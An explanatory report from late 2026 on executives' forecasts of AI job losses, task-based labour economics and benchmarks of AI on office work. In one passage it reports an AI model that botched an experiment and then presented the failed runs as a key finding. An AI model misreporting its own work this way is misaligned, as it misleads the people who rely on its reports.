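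By September Anthropic was publishing numbers again. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers three levels of disruption that the company had outlined for the American job market. In the headline scenario, a fifth of all white-collar jobs disappear in four years, whereas the earlier "half" referred only to entry-level ones. The two losses would be equal if 40% of white-collar jobs were entry-level, and the September scenario is the larger loss if the true share is lower. Anthropic presented it as one of three scenarios, so it should not be read as a new forecast from Amodei.

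Stories about his warning kept appearing in November, but they are weak evidence that he had issued a new one. On 3 November, Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, gave the prediction in almost the same terms as the January essay, including the verb "disrupt" and the range of one to five years. The headline leaves out "entry-level", which makes the forecast several times larger. On 25 November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, gave a softer version, that AI could replace "some" entry-level jobs. News stories had likewise repeated Suleyman's February forecast in May, when he had said nothing new.

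In early December, Amodei said that risks to employment could affect how fast the United States introduces AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. He also opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry.

### Farley and Ford's engineers

Farley's forecast was the largest. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, he said AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", as Fortune (2025) quotes him. He did not limit this to entry-level jobs, so the imaginary company with 100 office staff would lose 50 of them. He gave no date. He was discussing the shortage of skilled tradespeople and arguing that American education pushes too many young people towards university and office work.

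*Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that Ford hired the veterans over the previous three years. The hiring therefore began around the middle of 2023, two years before Ford's chief executive, Farley, predicted at Aspen that half of office work would end. A year after his speech, the round-up on 华尔街见闻 cited the hiring as proof that leaders had changed their message, but the dates do not support its claim that the hiring followed the prediction.

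Ford hired them to fix its quality problems. Recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The veterans train younger engineers, hold compulsory weekly reviews to find weak points in a design, and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said that AI is only as good as the information used to train it and that the company had paid too little attention to its most experienced people. This is a useful example of AI failing without expert staff, but it is not a retraction by Farley, and 350 engineers are too few to show much about tens of millions of office workers.

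Farley has hardly softened his message. On 30 September 2026 he told reporters that spreadsheet jobs in finance, call-centre jobs and entry-level programming jobs would "definitely" be changed and eliminated in "at least this first inning of AI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’*, also reports his view that AI would mostly help mechanics and electricians. On that occasion he did not repeat his earlier figure of "half", and he named a narrower group of occupations. But he sounded surer about them, and "first inning" implies that more job losses would follow.

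### Huang had nothing to take back

Huang makes the same distinction as Suleyman, but more fully. At Startup School, an event the start-up investor Y Combinator held in summer 2026, he said that the story that AI destroys jobs was completely backwards and that people were confusing tasks with jobs. He argued that a job has a purpose that takes many tasks to achieve, so AI can take over some of the tasks without removing the job.

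According to 凤凰网, Huang's examples were software engineers and radiologists. AI does more and more of the coding and the reading of scans, yet by his figures software engineering jobs had grown by about 10% in a year and radiology jobs by about 20% over several years. He said hospitals had queues of patients and companies had software they had never got round to writing, so working faster let them do more and hire more people. He accepted that every job would change and that some occupations would disappear.

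Huang had long held this position before it became fashionable, although the site's headline made him look like a fellow convert by putting him next to Altman's admission. TechRadar had already listed Nvidia with OpenAI among the doubters in the summer of 2025, when Farley made his forecast.

### How the changes compare

| | Earlier position | Later position | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Many jobs would vanish; more entry-level losses by May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse"; AI will still handle "wide swaths" of today's jobs | Date and size; he admits an error |
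| Amodei | Half of entry-level jobs and 10–20% unemployment in one to five years | A "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss | Tone in May 2026; by June fewer numbers but a longer-lasting loss |
| Suleyman | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | Tasks are not jobs; more automation of roles in the long run | Tone and degree of automation; he denies any change |
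| Farley | Half of all American white-collar workers, no date | Several kinds of office job "definitely" changed and eliminated | Narrower, but more certain |
| Huang | Nvidia thought the warnings overblown | Tasks are not jobs; some occupations will vanish | Nothing clear |

Altman's admission was the most candid of these, but it is also the hardest to use, because he had published no dated forecast and has not replaced his old expectation with one that anyone could check. Amodei and Suleyman conceded less, but their forecasts can still be checked. If American unemployment has stayed well below 10% by the end of May 2030, Amodei's 2025 warning will not have come true, though he could fairly answer that he only said "could". Suleyman's forecast can be checked in August 2027. Farley gave no date for his "literally half" forecast, so no deadline can show that it was wrong.

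### Leaders who went on warning

Even in the weeks of the supposed retreat, some executives were saying the opposite. Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the telephone company Verizon, told a Bloomberg conference in early June that AI would replace "a large percentage" of the company's customer service work, as CXM reported in its article about Suleyman. Schulman, like Farley, employs the kind of people he was talking about. That makes such statements easier to check than a forecast for the whole economy, because Verizon either goes on employing customer service staff in similar numbers or it doesn't. (Schulman did say "work", so the trouble over tasks and jobs applies here as well.)

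Amodei told the audience in Manhattan that companies could choose between layoffs and doing more with the same staff. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, had been blunter in September 2025, predicting that rich people would use AI to replace workers, with "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" (Fortune, 2026).

Elon Musk is the strangest inclusion among the leaders said to have changed their message, because only his tone changed. According to the round-up on 华尔街见闻, he moved from gloomy forecasts about office workers to the view that work will become optional, more like a hobby. But if people work only as a hobby, AI has taken nearly all the jobs, which is a more extreme forecast than the one that made Amodei notorious.

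## If AI does most of the tasks in a job, does the job disappear?

A job can survive when AI does most of its tasks, and the number of people who do it can even grow. That depends mainly on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper, and on whether a person still has to do the remaining tasks. Suleyman therefore had good grounds for telling Patel that tasks were not jobs. But the economics he appealed to doesn't guarantee that the jobs will last, and a job does disappear if AI does all of its tasks.

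### The task model

The best-known version of the task model comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, they treated a job as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, such as adding up a ledger, and "nonroutine" if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque.

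"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" argues that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in others. A lawyer with a better search tool, for example, does better legal research but still has to make the argument. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this account. From the 1970s, people spent less of their working time on routine tasks and more on solving problems and dealing with other people, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Much of it happened within occupations that kept their names. This is good evidence for Suleyman's narrower point that a role can survive while its tasks change.

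In 2003 very few programs could "solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments", as Autor and colleagues put it, and today's AI does both. Their reasoning still holds as long as the tasks left to people are imperfect substitutes for the automated ones, so that having more of one doesn't fully make up for having less of the other. For example, a client with flawless accounts may still need someone to advise on whether to sell the business.

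Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, asked what happens to the demand for people as machines take over more tasks. They separated three effects:

- **Displacement.** Software reconciles the accounts, so the firm needs fewer hours of people's time for the same output.
- **Productivity.** Accounts become cheaper to produce, customers buy more, and the firm needs more of the work that software can't do.
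- **Reinstatement.** New tasks appear in which people have the advantage, such as testing an AI agent before anyone lets it near the ledger.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always reduces the share of an industry's income that goes to workers, and new tasks always raise it. Workers' total earnings can rise or fall, depending on how the effects balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned against assuming that a technology that raises productivity must also raise demand for labour. They were especially worried about machines only slightly better than the people they replace. Such machines displace workers without making the product much cheaper, so a mediocre AI system could be worse for accountants than an excellent one.

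New tasks have contributed a great deal to past job growth. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. But they also estimated that over the previous 30 years displacement had sped up while the creation of new tasks had slowed. There is no guarantee that enough new tasks will appear to offset the work AI takes over.

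### A worked example

Suppose 100 accountants prepare company accounts, and AI takes over a share *s* of the hours each set requires. Each set then needs only (1−*s*) of the human time it did before. If the AI costs nothing and the price is proportional to labour time, the price also falls to (1−*s*) of its old level.

How many more sets customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If *e* stays the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of (1−*s*)^(−*e*). Multiplying the time per set by the number of sets gives the change in employment:

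(1−*s*) × (1−*s*)^(−*e*) = (1−*s*)^(1−*e*)

Now let AI take over 80% of the hours, so that *s* = 0.8 and the price falls by four-fifths.

| Elasticity of demand | Sets sold, if 100 before | Accountants, if 100 before | Accountants if labour was only half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 45 | 26 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 1,118 | 224 | 43 |

The same AI therefore removes more than half the jobs or more than doubles them, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. At an elasticity of exactly 1, customers buy five times as many sets, each needing a fifth of the labour, and all 100 accountants keep their jobs. Amodei described something like this when he said the last 10% of a job would grow to fill the day.

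In the last column, wages make up only half the price, and rent, insurance and other costs make up the rest. Saving 80% of the labour would then cut the price by only 40%, and employment would fall at all three elasticities. The elasticity would have to be more than 3 to keep all 100 accountants in work.

The calculations so far also make the generous assumption that AI is free. If labour is again the whole price, but AI costs 90% as much as the labour it replaces, the price falls by 8% and only 23 of the 100 accountants remain, even at an elasticity of 1.5. This result illustrates Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning about mediocre machines.

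The formula also holds pay, working hours and quality constant, and assumes that people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. Its least plausible assumption is that elasticity stays the same however cheap accounts become. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, and it won't buy more because the price falls. The extra demand would have to come from new customers or new services, such as monthly forecasts for small shops that never had an accountant. Alex Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine of the ten lose their jobs.

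Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, but *s* is a share of hours. If the automated tasks take up only a fifth of the week, as they do for the project manager in the earlier example, *s* is 0.2. Employment then falls to 89 at an elasticity of 0.5 or rises to 112 at 1.5. His forecast could therefore come true with little change in the size of the profession.

### Why "all" is so different from "most"

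At an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives 316 accountants when AI does 90% of the hours and 1,000 when it does 99%. At 100% it gives none, because however many sets customers buy, none needs human time. At an elasticity of 1, all 100 accountants keep their jobs until AI does all the hours, when they all lose them at once. The decline is gradual only when demand is inelastic, with *e* below 1. At 0.5, the practice would have 45 accountants at 80% and 10 at 99%.

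The figure of 1,000 accountants is unrealistic, since they would be producing a thousand times as many accounts as before. Demand would run out long before that, so employment might rise for a while and then start to fall well before full automation. But at full automation employment would still be zero, regardless of demand.

This is why the difference between Suleyman's two phrases, "most" and "most, if not all", matters. Demand can keep the accountants employed only if AI leaves some of the work to people. Suleyman used only "most" when he spoke of automation, but he gave no reason why automation should stop there.

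### Bottleneck tasks

The formula treats the remaining 20% of hours like any others, but the rest of the job may depend on them. A bottleneck task is one that AI can't yet do and that limits the whole job's output.

Economists often explain bottlenecks with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model calculates the quality of the final product by multiplying the quality of each step rather than adding them up. Five steps at 90% give a product at 59%, and a single step at zero brings the whole product to zero. Similarly, one clause that lets the other side walk away can ruin a contract whose other four clauses are excellent.

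Gans and Goldfarb applied this to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

In the model described in Imas's essay, the quality of a task is proportional to the time a person spends on it, and a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks. Suppose a job has five tasks and AI takes over one. The worker now has 25% more time for each of the other four. If AI does its task as well as the worker did, output is multiplied by 1.25 four times, which raises it by 144%. Output still rises as long as the quality of AI's work on that task is above about 41% of the worker's. If AI takes over four of the five tasks, the threshold is about 67% for each.

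These numbers are too high, because the quality of people's work doesn't rise in proportion to the time they spend on it. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a client's problem doesn't give advice five times as good. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it explains how partial automation can raise a worker's pay.

It also casts doubt on the usual measures of exposure, which count the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Imas's essay cites a 2023 estimate that about 19% of American workers could see at least half their tasks affected by language models. Gans and Goldfarb argue that forecasting job losses by adding up the risk to each task overstates them when the tasks depend on one another. The order of the tasks also matters, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If AI can do three consecutive steps of an audit,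 a person might need to check only the last one, whereas three steps scattered through the audit would need three separate handovers.

Gans and Goldfarb found that firms may adopt several automation tools at once, even when AI improves smoothly. Imas's essay gives one reason, using the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. A firm that automates it must still pay the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but saves the whole salary if it was the last one. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to invest when a job is almost fully automated. One reader commented under the essay that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

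The essay concludes that jobs that mainly involve one or two tasks, such as long-distance lorry driving, are in more danger than management consulting, which combines at least seven. That is plausible if AI automates one task at a time, but less plausible if a single general system learns all seven within a year or two, which is roughly what Suleyman predicts.

### What happened in programming

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has advanced furthest there and programmers leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools were as widespread.

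Researchers looked at three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes, and produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install, so most of the gain didn't reach users.

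Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready, and those steps didn't speed up nearly as much. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. (This measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and has nothing to do with customers. Below 1, the two inputs are complements.)

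At 0.25, even unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 26% on their formula, unless AI took over that stage too. This assumes that 1% more code initially raises that output by 0.5%.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in any of them in how much people used new apps in the first three months. This suggests that demand may not grow enough to absorb all the extra output, although many apps were already free, so their price could hardly fall, and people take time to find new ones. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which many programmers work on.

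*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before the order.

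He and his colleagues attribute a smaller increase of about 46% to AI itself, after allowing for other changes at the company. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain came as they used them more. The increase seems to have been real work, since the typical code change got larger and the company didn't have to reverse a greater share of changes. But the company was close to an ideal site, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on spending. The gain in older parts of the code was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. AI is free in the worked example, but the company's spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

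The bottleneck here was review, and the company dealt with it partly by having people review a smaller share of changes. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. A second person looked at 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also looked less closely, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Together the two studies support both sides of the argument about jobs. Demirer and colleagues show how much human work still stood between AI's code and a finished product. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, AI took over a good part of one such bottleneck in less than a year, with no obvious harm so far. (Reversals are a crude test, because code can be hard to maintain for years without anyone reversing it.)

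### Who loses if the total holds up?

In the example of the 100 accountants, half the hours behind each set of accounts might be junior work and half senior work. If AI takes over all of the junior hours and three-fifths of the senior ones, it does 80% of the work overall. With an elasticity of 1, the practice still employs 100 people, but they all do what senior accountants used to do, so there is no work left to hire new graduates for.

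Existing juniors who can already do the senior work could move up. Next year's graduates would not be ready to, because people learn to judge a set of accounts partly by preparing hundreds of them. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Lorica (2026) discussed this "apprenticeship dilemma" with Neil Thompson, director of MIT's FutureTech research group. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but runs short of seniors in ten years. By then it may be able to poach seniors its rivals have trained, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

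He and colleagues found no significant difference in AI's effect on output between ordinary engineers and more senior ones. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests AI made juniors more productive too. But they studied people who had jobs at the company, so we can't tell from their finding how many juniors the company would go on hiring.

Pay can also move in the opposite direction from employment. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the ones that needed training. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting and stacking. Their numbers rose from 538,000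 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They argue that removing the simple tasks leaves a job that fewer people are qualified to do, while removing the difficult ones opens it to almost anybody. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because the clerks became so productive that demand for their work ran out, which is the inelastic case in the worked example.

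The same AI tool can have both effects within one office. A law firm's partner becomes more valuable when AI takes over the chore of reading thousands of documents, but that reading may be most of a first-year lawyer's job. If AI also took over the hardest legal analysis, less qualified people could do what was left, and the partner would have reason to worry. Suleyman's forecast refers to "most tasks" without specifying which, so it doesn't settle whose pay would rise.

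### Bank tellers and radiologists

People who expect jobs to survive AI often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over the teller's most familiar task, yet the number of American tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the *Automated Teller Machine* page from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Tellers still had other work at the counter. Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that a cash machine couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

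But teller employment fell after 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the fall to the smartphone. A cash machine does one of a teller's tasks, whereas people who bank by phone don't need to visit the branch at all. Tellers' other tasks protected their jobs only while customers kept coming in. Likewise, an accountant could keep every task that is difficult for AI and still lose the job if clients no longer needed accounts in their present form.

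Radiologists are the more hopeful example, and the one Huang uses. American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, according to Imas's essay, and these help radiologists rather than replace them. Besides reading images, radiologists handle the difficult cases and advise other doctors. The queues of patients that Huang mentioned provide the extra demand.

Even so, the job may change. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an article that examines Amodei's remark, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read the images. The hospital might have its radiologists both consult with doctors and supervise the AI, or it might split that work between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. The split could leave as many jobs as before, but a radiologist whose main skill was reading images might not be suited to either role.

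### What if AI takes the remaining tasks too?

All the hopeful cases rely on something that people still have to do. The objection is that AI keeps improving, so it may take over the bottleneck and then the new tasks as well. Oks, who is optimistic about the future, accepts much of this. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Oks calls the cash machine story "a comforting narrative" and can't see why a fully automated organisation would need people.

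A bottleneck even attracts automation, because removing it is so valuable. In the *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) model, machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are complements, investment favors those with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. The owners of the machines receive a growing share of income. The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar on a small scale when it used AI on its backlog of unreviewed code.

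Suleyman can't easily dismiss this objection. He raised it himself in *The Coming Wave*, and although he earlier told Patel that people would be left with judgment, he now expects AI to acquire that too.

One reply is that people would still have work even if AI could do everything better. A law partner who types faster than the secretary still leaves the typing to the secretary, because the partner's time is worth more spent on other work. Similarly, a firm with a limited amount of AI would use it where it gained most and leave the rest to people. Gans (2025) sets out this argument in the lecture slides *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, then criticises it for a "Lump of AI" fallacy, presumably the assumption that the amount of AI is fixed. A law firm can rent more AI even though it can't copy its best partner.

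Even if the argument is right and there is work for everyone who wants it, that work might not pay a decent wage. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, and anyone can buy as much of it as they like, few clients will pay an accountant much more than that.

A better reply is that the change will take time. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether organisations use a technology depends on much more than what it can do. Narayanan still expects jobs to become radically different, and accepts that AI able to improve itself could change the outlook. Thompson likewise told Lorica that the effect on most occupations may be gradual, with adoption lagging behind what AI can do. This is a good argument against mass unemployment by August 2027, but a weaker one against mass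 unemployment by 2040, because employers will have had plenty of time to adapt by then.

The remaining reply is that people will find new things to do, as they have before. *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of research by Autor and three co-authors, reports that new kinds of work pay more because they create demand for expertise that few people yet have. Government can help create such work. For instance, the factories that America built during the Second World War seem to have moved local people into better-paid and more skilled jobs.

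However, this depends on people learning the new tasks before AI does. In the past they had years, because someone had to design a new machine or write a new program for each task. A general AI system might be able to do a new task the day somebody thinks of it. Checking AI's code was a fairly new task in 2025, and within a year AI was reviewing more code changes than people were at He and colleagues' company.

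## Can AI already do most white-collar tasks?

AI can probably do more than half of the office tasks that are clearly defined in advance. It does worse on open-ended work, and there is little sign that offices have handed over even the tasks it does well. This assessment dates from early December 2026, ten months after Suleyman made his forecast and two months before its 12-to-18-month window opens. It is provisional because the models are improving quickly.

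### What would count

For the forecast to come true, AI must do more than half of white-collar tasks, as well as a competent professional would, without anyone finishing or correcting its work. It must also do this in ordinary offices. A good test can cover the first three conditions, but showing that AI meets the last one requires data on real use.

Even the first condition is hard to test, because somebody has to choose the tasks. For GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, experts helped design tasks they thought represented their occupations. But people in the same occupation can do different work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think mainly of running activities and renting out equipment, while someone at a city community centre might spend much more time on room bookings and paperwork.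 A model could do most of one person's tasks and few of the other's.

Test designers also tend to give the AI all the information it needs, so somebody has already done the work of finding and checking it. In an office, an accountant may have to ring a client to find out what a payment was for, and a project manager may have to work out which of two bosses to believe.

### Epoch's own work

In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran one of the strictest tests by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no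 human help, which is close to what full automation would require.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded AI models' work against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. Work by the top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

A score of 65% does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. They say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a human had submitted it. The requirements the models missed may also have been the harder ones.

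One of the failures shows why someone has to check the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, but set their computation limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but anyone who trusted the report would have been misled. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

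Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 17 points in about a month, while that of OpenAI's did not rise. Yet the two models roughly tied on Epoch's index of many other benchmarks, so models with similar general scores can differ greatly in how useful they are at work.

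Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, but not of an employee.

Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so its results may not apply to an accounts department. They may also understate how much of Epoch's own work AI can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult, but it also leaves those successes out of the score.

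### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients paid for. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. This rate fits Suleyman's forecast better than Epoch's average does, because it counts finished pieces of work rather than requirements met.

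When the index appeared, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores for its own Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and for GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives these numbers.

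Some of the rise up to July probably came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The usual limit was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. This was a fair test, since no person took part and a company could set up the same arrangement. It might save the company money, since it would cost a quarter of the average freelancer's fee.

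Hinchcliffe estimates that the leading score had been doubling roughly every three months, and warns against projecting that pace to 2030. The pace can't last even until next spring, because two more doublings from 41.3% would give 165%. But the best model's score has to rise by less than nine percentage points to pass 50%, the threshold for "most" tasks.

The index covers an unusual mix of projects, though, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio and graphic design as well as data analysis and web apps. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The advertisement is marketing, but almost none of the published examples look like a contract or a ledger. Since much of this work depends on seeing, hearing and operating specialist software, the index may understate how well AI handles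 office documents. It may also overstate AI's abilities, because a freelancer's client has usually written down what the job is.

### The four professions Suleyman named

AI scores higher on tests that are closer to ordinary office work. Mercor, a company that works with professionals to build tests for AI, has a test covering investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The tasks would take a person several hours, and the AI does them with Google's office programs. The best score at the end of September was 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. On a separate accounting test, which uses spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software, the best score was 61.8%. Both results are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

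The closest test for marketing and project management is AutomationBench, from Zapier, which connects office programs to one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran a version with 657 tasks across 40 simulated programs, including Gmail, Slack and the customer database Salesforce. The AI agent must complete each task and follow company rules.

On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best scores by late November were 68% in marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources. A different model led in each of the last two departments, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first or tied for first in the other four.

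| Profession | Nearest test | Best score | How good a match it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Mercor, professional services | 75.5% (September) | Corporate law only, combined with banking and consulting |
| Accounting | Mercor, accounting | 61.8% (September) | Close |
| Marketing | Zapier, marketing | 68% (November) | Routine steps in office programs, not the quality of a campaign |
| Project management | Zapier, operations | 68% (November) | Loose, with nobody to persuade or chase |

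All four scores are above half. If these tests represented the four professions fairly, AI could already do most of the tasks, months before the start of the period Suleyman forecast. The last column gives reason to doubt that the tests are representative. A project manager updates records in several programs, for example, but the hard part of the job may be finding out why a supplier is late and getting the supplier to do something about it.

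Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle in such routine work. In Zapier's test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did a task for less than a dollar at a promotional price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price with the new model. Still, the most capable models are not cheap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

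Kan and colleagues' own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance. They chose fields where the strongest AI should matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. That is sensible for comparing the leading models, but it makes the test a poor guide to white-collar work as a whole. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although it had finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 at Epoch, so even the ranking of models depends on which kinds of office work are tested.

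### Why the scores disagree

The widest gap is between the Epoch test, where no model finished any task to the required standard, and the tests on which the best models score 60% or 70%. Differences in the kind of task explain part of this gap. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret the results.

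AI probably looks better on most tests than it is in most offices, because people who build tests prefer tasks with a clear right answer, which are easy to grade. They are more likely to include reconciling two accounts than finding out why a client is unhappy, though the second task may be what the client is paying for.

On the Remote Labor Index, AI models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety says AI finishes in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. AI still can't transcribe a piece of music well, though a skilled professional can do it quickly. So employers can't assume that AI will take over all the short tasks before the long ones.

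#### One success or many

Most tests measure how often a model succeeds, but an employer also needs to know how often it will fail at a task it has done correctly before. Fable 5.1, for example, usually but not always made an acceptable basic chart for Epoch on the first try.

Small differences in reliability grow over a long piece of work. Suppose a working day consists of 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the day's work. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 22% of its days without a mistake (0.97 to the 50th power). At 99%, it will complete 61% of its days without a mistake.

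That may help explain the results in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). ORGWorld tests agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Human employees also make mistakes, but they often notice and correct them before the day is over.

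#### Who checks the work

The Center for AI Safety tried using AI to check the projects in its Remote Labor Index. It had adjusted the AI judge to agree with human judges about older models, but the judge was too lenient with newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would still be useful for measuring progress, but a company that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

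In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and operating 3D software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

AI models are getting better at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, and greater skill with software won't fix that.

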